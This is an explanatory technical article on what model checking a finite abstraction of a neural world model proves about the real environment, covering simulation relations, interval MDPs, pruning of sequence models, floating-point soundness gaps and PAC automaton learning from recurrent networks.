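# What a model-checked abstraction of a neural world model guarantees about the real environment

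## The argument from a checked abstraction to the real environment

A neural world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. It takes the current state or camera image and an action as input, and outputs the next state or image, or a probability distribution over possible ones. Robots and game-playing programs use these models to simulate actions before taking them.

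Some researchers want to use world models for verification, such as proving that a robot will never hit a wall. Because a large network is hard to analyse directly, they extract a small finite model from it, called an abstraction, in which each state stands for a set of the network's states. They then run a model checker, a program that searches a finite model exhaustively. If the search finds no route to a collision, this proves only that the abstraction contains none. The result applies to the robot only if the abstraction accurately represents the network and the network accurately represents the world, and the model checker does not test either condition.

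### What a world model predicts

An agent rarely sees the full state of its environment. It has a history of observations and past actions, which the world model compresses into an internal state. The model uses this state and a proposed action to predict a distribution over the next internal state, and often over the next observation, the reward or a safety cost as well. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models fail, gives roughly this definition.

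World models differ in what their internal state retains. Dreamer, which learns behaviour from imagined trajectories, predicts how a compact summary of its observations changes over time. MuZero, which plans by tree search, predicts only the rewards, values and moves that the search needs, and never reconstructs an observation. OccWorld predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied.

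The choice matters for verification because no abstraction can recover information the network has discarded. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that determines whether an action is safe. A checker working on an abstraction of a reward-only model would then treat the two histories as the same, however carefully the abstraction was built.

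"World model" can also mean a representation of the world's state inside a network that performs some other task. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the term this way. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner's control network represents the robot's position on a floor plan. The paper leaves the effect of actions to future work. Such a representation doesn't predict how the state changes, so a safety check has no transitions to explore.

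### Finite models and model checking

The simplest finite model is a transition system, which has a finite set of states, at least one of them initial, and arrows showing which state can follow which. States have labels, which are propositions such as "collision" or "charging". An execution is an endless path along the arrows. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of executions, and a system has the property if all its executions belong to the set. In model checking, engineers usually write the property as a formula over the labels.

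Alpern and Schneider also give the standard division of properties into two kinds. A safety property, such as "the robot never comes within a metre of the wall", forbids some bad thing. Any execution that violates it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. A liveness property, such as "the robot eventually reaches its charger", requires that a good thing eventually happen. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate a liveness property, since the good thing may still happen. With a deadline, as in "the robot reaches its charger within sixty seconds", the example becomes a safety property, because any failure is identifiable once sixty seconds have passed. Many properties are neither, but each is the intersection of one safety and one liveness property.

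Model checking, as Katoen (2007), in *Introduction*, the first lecture of a university course, defines it, is an automated technique that takes a finite-state model and a formal property and systematically checks whether the property holds. His small example shows what the exhaustive search buys. Three processes share a counter x:

- One adds 1 whenever x is below 200.
- Another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0.
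- The last resets x to 0 whenever x equals 200.

The checker explores the possible interleavings of the processes and finds one that breaks the rule that x stays between 0 and 200, although each process looks harmless. With x at 200, the subtracting process tests that x is above 0. Before it can subtract, the resetting process sets x to 0. The subtraction then takes x to −1. Tests might have run for a long time without hitting that order of events. The checker reports this execution, called a counterexample, and the programmer can repair the code by making each test and its update a single uninterruptible step.

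Many environments are random, and the usual finite model for them is a Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a finite set of states with an initial state, a finite set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and available action. Safety checking also needs labels but usually doesn't need the rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be random and may depend on the whole history. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the process becomes a Markov chain.

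The question for the checker is now quantitative: how probable is it that the system reaches a "collision" state? Without a fixed policy, the checker can compute the worst case over all policies. It gives every collision state the value 1 and every state from which no collision is possible the value 0. Then it repeatedly updates each remaining state by

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

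until the values settle. Take an invented robot near a wall with two actions. Steering stops the robot safely with probability 0.95 and hits the wall with probability 0.05. Braking stops it with probability 0.60, leaves it near the wall with probability 0.38, and hits the wall with probability 0.02. A policy that always brakes collides with probability 0.02 / (1 − 0.38), about 3.2%. A policy that steers at once collides with probability 5%, which is also the worst case over all policies.

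These numbers are invented for the example, and in practice somebody has to estimate them from data. An interval Markov decision process (interval MDP) represents the uncertainty in those estimates by giving each transition a range of probabilities. The checker then assumes an adversary, called nature, that picks the least favourable values in the ranges. Suppose braking hits the wall with probability between 0.01 and 0.04, leaves the robot near the wall with probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and otherwise stops it. Nature picks 0.04 and 0.4, and the collision probability for the braking policy rises to 0.04 / (1 − 0.4), about 6.7%.

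*Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017) requires every interval to be either exactly zero or wholly above zero, so all the processes in the set share one graph. The intervals can therefore allow a rare event to be more frequent, but they can't add an event that the model leaves out.

Most model checkers can't directly accept a world model that predicts distances, because a distance in metres takes infinitely many values. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the standard remedy, formal abstraction. The engineer builds a finite model, quantifies its error relative to the original system, and then checks an adjusted property that allows for that error. If the finite model satisfies the adjusted property, the original system has the original property. Alternatively, the engineer can keep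 the original property and include the error in the model as intervals. But with ten cells along each dimension, a state of six variables already needs a million cells, and Abate names scaling to large models as the main difficulty of the approach.

### A robot and a wall

One small example is enough to show the whole argument. A robot moves near a wall under a fixed policy, so the action drops out of the prediction. The world model predicts the next distance d′ from the current distance d, both in metres:

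d′ = 0.8d + 0.4.

Any distance below 1 is unsafe. The abstraction divides the distances into cells 0.5 wide. Each cell has arrows to cells that together cover every distance the network maps it to.

| Cell | Network's predictions from it | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1.0], labelled "unsafe" | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.5, 1.0] and [1.0, 1.5] |
| [1.0, 1.5] | [1.2, 1.6] | [1.0, 1.5] and [1.5, 2.0] |
| [1.5, 2.0] | [1.6, 2.0] | [1.5, 2.0] |
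| [2.0, 2.5] | [2.0, 2.4] | [2.0, 2.5] |
| [2.5, 3.0] | [2.4, 2.8] | [2.0, 2.5] and [2.5, 3.0] |

Suppose the robot starts in the cell [1.5, 2.0]. The only arrow from that cell leads back to it, so the check proves that predictions starting there stay at or above 1.5 for every horizon (the number of time steps the claim covers). The margin, the distance between the checked behaviour and the unsafe region, is 0.5. A start in [1.0, 1.5] also passes the check, since no arrow leads from there to the unsafe cell, but the proven bound is then 1.0 and the margin is zero.

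The abstraction also allows executions that the network never produces. One of them stays in the cell [2.5, 3.0] forever, whereas the network, started at 3.0, predicts 2.8, 2.64, 2.51 and then 2.41, leaving the cell on the fourth step. The checker would therefore raise a false alarm if it were used to verify that the distance eventually falls below 2.5.

From any distance in the range, the real robot's next distance may differ from the network's prediction by up to 0.05. This one-step error depends on the robot and the network and does not appear in the table, so the proof of a 0.5 margin would be the same if the error were 0.005 or 5.

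### The five premises

To get from the table to the robot, an engineer needs an argument with five premises:

1. The abstraction satisfies the property.
2. The abstraction covers the network: whatever the network can predict has a counterpart among the abstraction's executions.
3. The network matches the environment within a stated error.
4. The labels mean the same thing in the abstraction, the network and the environment.
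5. Operation stays within the domain where premises 2 to 4 hold.

The first two premises combine easily when the labels agree. If all of the abstraction's executions have the property, and the network's executions are all among them, then the network has the property too. The environment is harder to bring in because its executions are only near the network's, not among them. So it is seldom enough for premise 1 to just hold, and the engineer wants it to hold with a margin to set against the error in premise 3. This is like checking an adjusted property in formal abstraction, except that the margin here is for the step from the network to the environment.

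The model checker establishes only **Premise 1**. Katoen tells his students that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system", and that testing remains essential because model checking verifies models, not realisations. In 2007, an engineer had typically written the model by hand and could read it. Here the model approximates a neural network that itself approximates the real environment, so Katoen's warning applies to both approximations.

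**Premise 2**, the first link, can hold more or less strongly, depending on how the abstraction was extracted. An abstraction is *sound* if it has been proved to include every behaviour of the network on a stated domain. It is *probabilistically faithful* if a bound on its disagreement with the network holds with stated confidence under a stated sampling distribution. It is *empirically faithful* if it agreed with the network on tests and its agreement beyond those tests is unknown. The robot's table is sound because the formula is simple enough that the image of each cell can be computed exactly.

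In the probabilistic case, confidence is the chance that the data yielded a valid bound. It is separate from the failure probability, which is the chance that a run ends in a collision, so a claim can have 99% confidence and still allow one run in ten to fail.

Existing tools build finite models in different ways. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes one tool that abstracts a neural controller and its surroundings into a Markov decision process or interval MDP, and another that learns a finite automaton by querying a recurrent network. The paper's own method unrolls a sequence model's output step by step and prunes at a threshold, and a theorem bounds the resulting gap. All three produce a finite model, but a reader cannot tell from a checker's verdict on that model which grade of extraction was used.

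**Premise 3**, the second link, can't be taken for granted even for networks that perform well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful when its internal state preserves the state of the environment and evolves consistently with the true dynamics under the same actions. They examined state-of-the-art models on low-dimensional, well-defined dynamics, and none solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence for premise 3. A particular network's one-step error may still be small, but somebody has to measure it.

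Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (September 2026) show how far a proof can go without this premise. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, they study a car that must brake before an obstacle, using a camera to judge the distance. They write down the car's motion as equations and replace the camera with a small trained network that renders an image for each state. (They call this renderer a world model, though it does not predict the next state.) They then compute bounds on the states the car can reach, without extracting a finite abstraction. Of 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed, the procedure proved 4,677 safe, found failures in 3,498, and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which it had not yet analysed. This took 550 GPU-hours. The proofs apply to a car with the synthetic camera. The images used for training and testing came from a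 driving simulator, and they acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

Another way to deal with the premise is to replace the learned network. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) identifies the gap between model and environment as the limit on learned world models, and proposes using readable programs instead, with the governing law written down and verified. There is then no need to work out what a network has learned. But this works where someone already knows the law, and much of the reason for training a network is to model environments whose law is unknown.

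**Premise 4** can fail even when every prediction is perfect. Suppose that the robot's range sensor sits 0.6 metres behind its front bumper. The network predicts the sensor's reading without error and the reading never drops below 1.5, but the bumper comes as close as 0.9 metres to the wall. The engineer cared about the bumper's distance from the wall, but the label "unsafe" was defined by the sensor's reading. The problem is worse for internal states, because their coordinates usually have no physical meaning. Akinwande and colleagues note that a guarantee over a set of such states does not identify the real conditions it covers. Their renderer avoids the problem by tying each source of variation to a physical quantity, such as lighting, with a stated range.

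**Premise 5** concerns where the system goes after the proof is finished. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a rarely visited shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the training data contain no forklifts there. An error bound measured in the corridor can be correct without applying to the shortcut.

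Delgrange wants agents to learn "verifiable world models". A verifier could issue a certificate at any time covering both the property and the quality of the abstraction, and would mark routes like the shortcut as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and does not report a working system. It builds on earlier methods for learning world models with a measurable abstraction error, but Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of that error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. A robot that keeps learning and takes new routes is likely to violate both assumptions.

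## Sound abstractions: what holds for every behaviour of the network

Premise 2 is strongest when the abstraction is sound, because the argument then doesn't rely on test results or confidence levels. To prove soundness, an engineer needs a relation between the network and its abstraction that holds at the start and continues to hold after every time step.

### Simulation relations

A simulation relation pairs states of the network with states of the abstraction so that three conditions hold:

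1. Every initial state of the network has a partner among the abstraction's initial states.
2. If network state s has partner a, and the network can move from s to s′, then the abstraction has an arrow from a to a partner of s′.
3. Partners have the same labels.

In the robot example, the partner of a distance is the cell that contains it. If the distance is on the border between two cells, its partner is the upper one.

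Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any path of the network. By condition 1, s₀ has a partner a₀ from which the abstraction can start. By condition 2, the abstraction has an arrow from a₀ to a partner a₁ of s₁, then an arrow from a₁ to a partner a₂ of s₂, and so on for as long as the network's path lasts. By condition 3, this abstract path has the same labels at every step as the network's path. The property depends only on the labels, so if all paths of the abstraction have it, the network's path does too.

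The engineer checks condition 2 for one time step from each cell, and the conclusion holds for paths of any length.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, prove condition 2 for control networks that act in systems with known equations. They train the network on cells instead of exact states, so it chooses the same action everywhere in a cell and they don't have to bound how its output varies there. They illustrate this with mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. When the car accelerates to the right from a cell with positions 0 to 0.2 and speeds 0 to 0.02, it ends up in a box with positions 0.11 to 0.39 and speeds 0.015 to 0.025. That box overlaps four cells, so the abstraction needs an arrow to each.

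Labels need similar care, because a cell may contain both safe and unsafe states. Jin and colleagues count a proposition such as "safe" as true of a cell only if it is true of every state inside. The abstraction may therefore treat some safe states as unsafe, but never the reverse, so a safety check passed on the abstraction still proves that the network satisfies the property.

### Why a violation may be spurious

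The converse fails because the abstraction may contain extra paths, like the one in the robot's table that never leaves [2.5, 3.0]. Large cells can also cause false alarms. Suppose the robot's table had one cell [0.5, 1.5] in place of two smaller ones. That cell would need the label "unsafe" because it contains distances below 1. A robot that starts at 1.2 would then trigger an alarm at once, although the network predicts that its distance will rise towards 2, through 1.36, 1.49 and so on.

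Jin and colleagues got a false alarm from an extra path in their abstraction of a pendulum. They tried to show that whenever the pendulum's angle is zero or negative, its angular velocity eventually becomes zero or positive. The check failed after exploring about 1,100 abstract states. They attribute the failure to the abstraction, in which a cell on the violating path had an arrow to the correct next cell but also one to a cell with negative velocity. The failed check therefore doesn't show that the pendulum itself violates the property.

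To test whether a counterexample is genuine, an engineer can look for a network state in its first cell whose path follows the counterexample. If one exists, the violation is genuine. Otherwise, the engineer splits the cells involved and repeats the model check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same loop for a different use of abstraction, in which a smaller network replaces a large one and becomes more precise after each spurious counterexample.

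Spurious paths are also the reason the proof covers only properties that must hold on every path. The abstraction may have a path to the charger even if the network has none.

### Bounds on probabilities

When the network predicts a distribution over next states, the abstraction can be an interval MDP. It is sound if, for all cells q and q′, every network state x in q, and every action, the network's probability of moving from x into q′ lies within the interval on the arrow from q to q′.

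Fix a policy that chooses its action by cell. Let p_k(x) be the network's probability of reaching a collision within k steps from x, and let U_k(q) be the highest collision probability that nature can achieve from q in the interval MDP. Then p_k(x) is at most U_k(q) for every x in q. With zero steps left, both are 1 in collision cells and 0 elsewhere. If the bound holds for k steps, then

p_{k+1}(x) ≤ Σ P(x, q′) · U_k(q′) ≤ U_{k+1}(q),

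where the sum runs over all cells q′ (outside the collision cells, where both sides are already 1). The first inequality uses the bound for k steps. The second holds because the network's own probabilities P(x, ·) are among the choices open to nature. The same argument with the lowest value in place of the highest gives a lower bound. Nature has to be free to choose afresh at every visit to a cell, since the network may be at a different point of the cell each time.

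A lower bound on the probability of failure is harder to preserve than an upper bound. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) verifies neural policies that choose actions at random, in environments given by equations. Its theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. But the abstraction labels a cell "fail" if any state in it fails, and when the states of a cell behave differently, the maximising player picks which part of the cell the system is in. Both choices raise the computed probability, even when nature acts to minimise it. Bacci and Parker therefore warn that the value computed with nature minimising is not necessarily a lower bound.

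Sound constructions also produce intervals that start at zero, as *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains. A conservative estimate of where a cell can lead may overlap cells that the system never enters, so the interval on an arrow to such a cell has to include both zero and some positive values. This breaks the earlier requirement that each interval be either exactly zero or wholly positive, so an engineer needs a checking algorithm that accepts these intervals.

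### An interval MDP from a neural dynamics model

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, introduced a way to build a sound interval MDP from a trained network. In their setting each action a has its own feed-forward network f_a, and the next state is

x′ = f_a(x) + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with a fixed, known spread. An action typically switches on one of several controllers. The specification can combine demands, such as always avoiding an obstacle and eventually reaching a target region.

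One method divides the state space into a grid of cells and uses the lowest and highest probability of moving from each cell to each other cell, including itself. These probabilities depend on where the network's predictions can fall, and for a nonlinear network the exact set of predictions is intractable to compute. The method therefore uses convex relaxation, which finds two linear functions for each cell, one that stays below the network's output there and one that stays above it. A linear function on a box takes its extreme values at the corners, so the corner values of these two functions are enough to enclose every prediction the network makes from the cell.

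The enclosure and the noise distribution together give an interval for each transition probability. Suppose the robot's network has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and from the cell [1.0, 1.5] it predicts between 1.2 and 1.6. The chance of landing in [1.5, 2.0] is highest when the prediction is 1.6, the value nearest the middle of the target cell, and lowest when it is 1.2. The interval is [0.066, 0.669], rounded outwards to stay sound. This is too wide to be very useful, but splitting the starting cell in half gives [0.066, 0.308] for the lower half and [0.307, 0.669] for the upper.

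Adams and colleagues automate this splitting. They start with a coarse grid and repeatedly divide the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. On each interval MDP, they compute the strategy that maximises the worst-case probability of meeting the specification over all transition probabilities the intervals allow. On the network, they take the action that this strategy prescribes for the cell containing the current state. Their theorem guarantees that the network's probability of success under the strategy lies between the worst-case and best-case values for the interval MDP.

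They tested the method on three learned models:

| State dimensions | Size of each network | Actions | States in final abstraction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 layers of 20 neurons | 4 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 (a car overtaking an obstacle) | 4 layers of 50 neurons | 7 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 layers of 100 neurons | 3 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The resulting bounds are shown as maps of the starting states. For the car, a cell is a "yes" if its lower bound is at least 0.95, a "no" if its upper bound is below 0.95, and undecided otherwise. Refinement resolved many undecided cells, using about a fifth of the states that a uniform grid at the finest resolution would need. In the five-dimensional case, the strategy either almost always or almost never succeeds from a large part of the domain, and the bounds are tight enough to show which.

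These guarantees apply to neural networks, but the networks are small. Their states have at most five coordinates, and an even grid of 15,000 cells over five dimensions would have fewer than seven intervals per dimension. The networks also carry no memory from step to step. Many world models are recurrent and do carry memory, but Adams and colleagues leave recurrent networks to future work.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions, so some newer work tries to get tighter bounds from each cell. Intervals are loose because they let the probability on each arrow vary almost independently, although one prediction fixes all of them together. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), which cites Adams and colleagues, aims for tighter and more efficient abstractions of stochastic systems. Other researchers leave out the network and build the interval MDP from measurements of the environment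 itself. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) do this in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, and *DARSY* (2026) offers a software tool for this.

### Pruning unlikely branches

A grid suits a network whose state is a few numbers, but sequence models, which output one token (a symbol from a fixed vocabulary) at a time, need a different construction. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* treats each partial output as a state. Starting from the empty output, the method follows every token the model might produce next, with the probability the model assigns it, and repeats this from each new state. The resulting tree would soon become too large to check.

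The method therefore drops unlikely branches. By default, it keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5%, abandons a branch once its total probability falls below 0.0001, and stops after 20 tokens. It assigns all the probability of the dropped branches to special end states instead of rescaling the remaining probabilities, so the amount lost is known exactly.

The theorem follows from this bookkeeping. Let φ be a property of complete outputs, such as "the steps are in a permitted order". If P_D is its probability in the pruned tree, P_M its probability in the model, and δ the total probability dropped, then

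P_D ≤ P_M ≤ P_D + δ.

The lower bound holds because every branch in the tree is a real path of the model with its original probability. The upper bound assumes the worst case, in which every dropped branch would have satisfied φ. Partial outputs that break the output grammar cannot be completed into valid outputs, so the paper leaves their probability out of δ.

For a given input, this bound is deterministic. It comes from adding up probabilities that the model outputs, without sampling, so no confidence level applies. Claims about a whole population of inputs also require either that the test covers every input or that the tested inputs represent those the model will receive in use.

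The bound is more informative when the model's predictions are more concentrated. The main case study is a small GPT-2 network that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part. Averaged over the test inputs, the version trained on 70% of the data completes a valid plan with a probability between 0.974 and 1. For the version trained on 1%, the range is 0.128 to 0.991, which gives almost no information. Lowering the token threshold to 0.01% helps only a little, because the 70% version still loses about 1.9% of the probability to many very unlikely continuations.

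Safety depends on the upper bound. In the versions trained on at least 10% of the data, the pruned trees contain no plan with its steps in the wrong order. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that the model never produces one. By the theorem, the probability of a misordered plan is at most δ, which averages 15.5% for the 10% version and 2.6% for the 70% version.

A method that drops branches without counting them can give a wrong result, as an earlier experiment shows. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, checked a game-playing policy that must dodge falling objects while climbing a wall. A model that kept only the policy's most likely action in each state had 8,192 states and a collision probability of 0. A model that included every action the policy might take had 40,960 states and a collision probability of 1.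 The shortcut did not change the result in their other two games, so agreement in one environment is no reason to trust the shortcut in another.

A world model that predicts tokens under a fixed policy has the same form as these sequence models, so the theorem would apply to it, but the bounds can become loose over long horizons. If pruning loses 2% of the remaining probability at each step, only 13% is left after 100 steps, and the upper bound on the probability of a collision can't be below 87%. The paper's experiments do not include outputs much longer than 20 tokens.

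### Where a soundness claim breaks in practice

All of these proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but a running network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this rounding can make a verified claim false. They used a verifier meant to decide whether any small change to an image can alter a network's classification of it. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier only just accepted it as robust, then used the verifier to find a nearby image that was very close to being misclassified. Finally, they added tiny random changes to that nearby image to try to make the running network misclassify it. Across two trained networks and five implementations of the same arithmetic, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

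The result of a floating-point sum also depends on the order of operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0 when a computer adds from left to right, and 1 when the large terms cancel first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks with hidden switches that respond to such differences. One of these networks classifies 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the ten verifier set-ups tested in the paper caught all the switches.

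Both papers study attacks, and a world model built in good faith is much less likely to hit such a case. But rounding can break a simulation relation without any attacker. Suppose the robot's network stores its weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common on AI hardware, which rounds 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.80078125 and 0.400390625. From 1.999 the network now predicts about 2.001, but the table has no arrow from [1.5, 2.0] to [2.0, 2.5]. A checker would prove that a robot starting in [1.5, 2.0] never gets more than 2 metres from the wall, while the running network's predictions settle near 2.01.

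Jia and Rinard argue that a small safety margin is not enough, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor. With a proved bound on the rounding error, the engineer can widen each cell's image by that bound before drawing the arrows, and the simulation argument then covers the running network. The bound depends on how a particular implementation does its arithmetic, so Jia and Rinard ask that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

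Soundness can also fail at the edge of the grid. In the two-dimensional test by Adams and colleagues, the grid runs from −2 to 2 in each direction and the noise has a variance of 0.2. If the network predicts 1.5 for one coordinate, there is about a 13% chance that the noise carries the state past 2 in a single step. They assign this probability to an extra "outside" state that the system cannot leave, and count it as failure. A program that instead moved such states back to the nearest cell, or rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, would still produce a finite model, but the resulting bound would be invalid.

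A search that stops early leaves a similar gap in the guarantee. Jin and colleagues set a limit of 10 million abstract states, and two of their four systems reached it: a pole balanced on a cart, and a line of four cars that must not collide. Their results mark both properties as verified, with a note that the search was incomplete. For those two systems, the check found no violation among the states it visited, but it doesn't guarantee that the properties hold on all paths.

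The last error is to compute a cell's image from the network's output at the corners alone. For the robot's original network this is correct, because the formula is linear. Take instead

d′ = 0.9 + 2 · |d − 1.25|,

which a network with two standard units can represent exactly. At both ends of the cell [1.0, 1.5] the prediction is 1.4. A program that looks only at the ends would draw a single arrow from the cell back to itself, and the checker would prove that the distance never drops below 1. But from 1.25 the network predicts 0.9, which is unsafe. Linear bounds avoid the mistake: on this cell the output lies between the constants 0.9 and 1.4, so the abstraction gets an arrow to the unsafe cell as well.

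### A perfect first link without a second

Suppose an engineer avoids all of these errors and proves, for the network exactly as it runs, that a robot starting in [1.5, 2.0] never comes within 1.5 metres of the wall. The proof uses the network's weights, the cells and the rounding rules, but no measurements of the robot.

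## Abstractions learned from samples: statistical guarantees and measured agreement

A recurrent network's internal state may contain hundreds of numbers, far too many for the grids described above. To get a finite model of such a network, researchers usually run it on many input sequences and build an automaton that reproduces its outputs. Whether the automaton is probabilistically faithful or only empirically faithful depends on how they test it.

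### Learning an automaton from queries

The standard method works on words, which are finite sequences of letters from a fixed alphabet. For the robot near the wall, the letters could be f (drive forward), r (reverse) and b (brake). A deterministic finite automaton reads a word one letter at a time, follows the matching arrow to the next state, and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. A network can accept words too. For example, the robot's network could accept a sequence of commands when it predicts that they end in a collision. The language of an automaton or network is the set of words it accepts.

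Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, reconstructs an unknown language from two kinds of query. A membership query takes a word and returns whether it is in the language. An equivalence query takes an automaton and returns either "correct" or a word that the automaton classifies wrongly.

Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, traces L* on the language of ab repeated zero or more times. Membership queries show that the empty word and ab are in the language, while a, b and aa are not. The first automaton that fits these answers has two states, and both a and b lead from the start to the same state. Since the automaton accepts ab, it also accepts bb. An equivalence query returns bb as a counterexample, L* separates the states reached by a and b, and the next automaton is correct. If some finite automaton accepts exactly the target language, L* ends with the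 smallest one that does.

Running a network on a word settles a membership query. Nothing comparable settles an equivalence query, which concerns infinitely many words. Angluin suggested random sampling for such cases, and Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, apply a probabilistic algorithm of this kind to neural networks. The program draws words at random and compares the network's output with the automaton's. If they differ on any word, that word becomes the counterexample. If they agree on all of them, the program returns the automaton. The i-th test uses

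rᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

words, rounded up, where ε is the tolerated probability of disagreement on a random word and 1 − δ is the confidence.

To derive the formula, suppose a candidate automaton disagrees with the network on a random word with probability above ε. The chance that r independent words all miss the disagreement is then below (1 − ε)^r, which is at most e^(−εr). For r = rᵢ this equals δ/2ⁱ. Over all the tests, these chances add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + … = δ. So with confidence 1 − δ, no automaton with an error above ε ever passes. The term i · ln 2 is needed because each new test gives another poor candidate a chance to pass by luck.

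With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 369 words and the tenth needs 993. An automaton that passes is called probably approximately correct (PAC), where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

### What the guarantee permits

An automaton within the bound may still disagree with the network on up to 1% of words, possibly including every word on which the network predicts a collision. Suppose the automaton misses all of these collisions, and the words that lead to them have a total probability of 0.001. The first test, which uses 369 words, has a probability of 0.999³⁶⁹, about 69%, of including none of them. If that happens, the automaton passes and the model checker finds no collision, but the guarantee is still true because 0.1% is less than 1%.

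The bound carries over to the checked property. If no word in the automaton's language violates the property, the network and the automaton disagree on every violating word the network accepts, so the probability that a random word is one of these is at most ε. An engineer could get the same bound without an automaton by drawing random words and looking for violations directly. With the automaton, however, one bound on the disagreement covers every property checked later, and a model checker can search the automaton for violations too rare to appear in a sample.

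All these percentages depend on how the program draws its words. A common scheme stops with a fixed probability before each letter and otherwise picks the letter uniformly at random. With a stopping probability of 0.1, the average word has nine letters, and fewer than 3 words in 100,000 reach 100 letters. The network and the automaton could therefore disagree on every word of 100 letters or more without affecting the guarantee.

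A particular ten-letter word has a probability of about 6 in 10 million under this scheme. Suppose the robot carries out the same ten commands every morning. The network could predict a collision for that sequence and the automaton could miss it. The 1% bound would still hold, even though they would disagree on every run the robot makes.

If each word is at most c times as likely in operation as in sampling, the probability of disagreement in operation is at most c · ε. For the morning route, c is about 1.7 million, which makes the bound useless. Mayr describes the learning algorithms as "distribution-free", meaning they work for any distribution the engineer chooses, but a bound measured under one distribution doesn't transfer to another.

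### When no small automaton fits

Recurrent networks can have languages that no finite automaton matches, and L* may then keep producing larger automata that all fail the test. The version in Mayr's thesis therefore stops when the automaton exceeds a set number of states or a query exceeds a set length, and returns the last candidate. The original guarantee doesn't apply to that candidate because it has just failed its test.

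The failed test still gives some information. If k of the r words showed a disagreement, then at confidence 1 − δ for that test alone, Mayr derives an error bound of

ε* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from r. Three disagreements among the 993 words of the tenth test give about 2.2%, compared with the intended 1%. The formula is loose, so the true error may well be lower.

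How much the random sampling matters depends on the network. Mayr trained one network on a simple language, the words over a and b that end in a, together with the empty word. All 100 extraction runs returned the correct automaton. Another network had learned its target badly, with an error of 0.43 on test sequences. Mayr ran the extraction on it 20 times with a limit of ten states, and every run hit the limit. The runs returned six different automata because each drew different random words. A property could hold in one of the six and fail in another, so an engineer who ran the extraction once would not know how much the verdict depended on the words drawn.

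World models usually output probabilities, which an automaton that only accepts or rejects can't represent. *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) extends PAC learning to automata with probabilities on their transitions. It treats next-symbol distributions as interchangeable when they are equivalent under a relation the user chooses, and that choice determines how much detail is kept. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) moves to tree automata, a richer class of machine.

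### Checking the automaton or searching the network

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to model-check an extracted automaton. The first finishes the extraction and then runs the model checker, while the second checks each draft of the automaton as L* is still learning.

A second automaton, the specification, expresses the property by accepting every word the network is permitted to accept. For the robot, the property could be that a collision happens only after three commands in a row without braking. The specification then accepts exactly the words that contain three such commands in a row. A violation is a word that the network accepts but the specification rejects.

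Their method, property-directed verification, repeats these steps:

1. L* proposes a small automaton from its membership queries.
2. A model checker looks for a word that the automaton accepts and the specification rejects.
3. If there is one, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts the word too, the violation is genuine and the search ends. Otherwise the word goes back to L* as a counterexample.
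4. If there is none, the program draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such word goes back to L*. If none turns up, the program reports that the network satisfies the property.

Step 4 tests only for words that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Words that the automaton accepts and the network rejects can cause false alarms, which step 3 catches, but they can't hide a violation.

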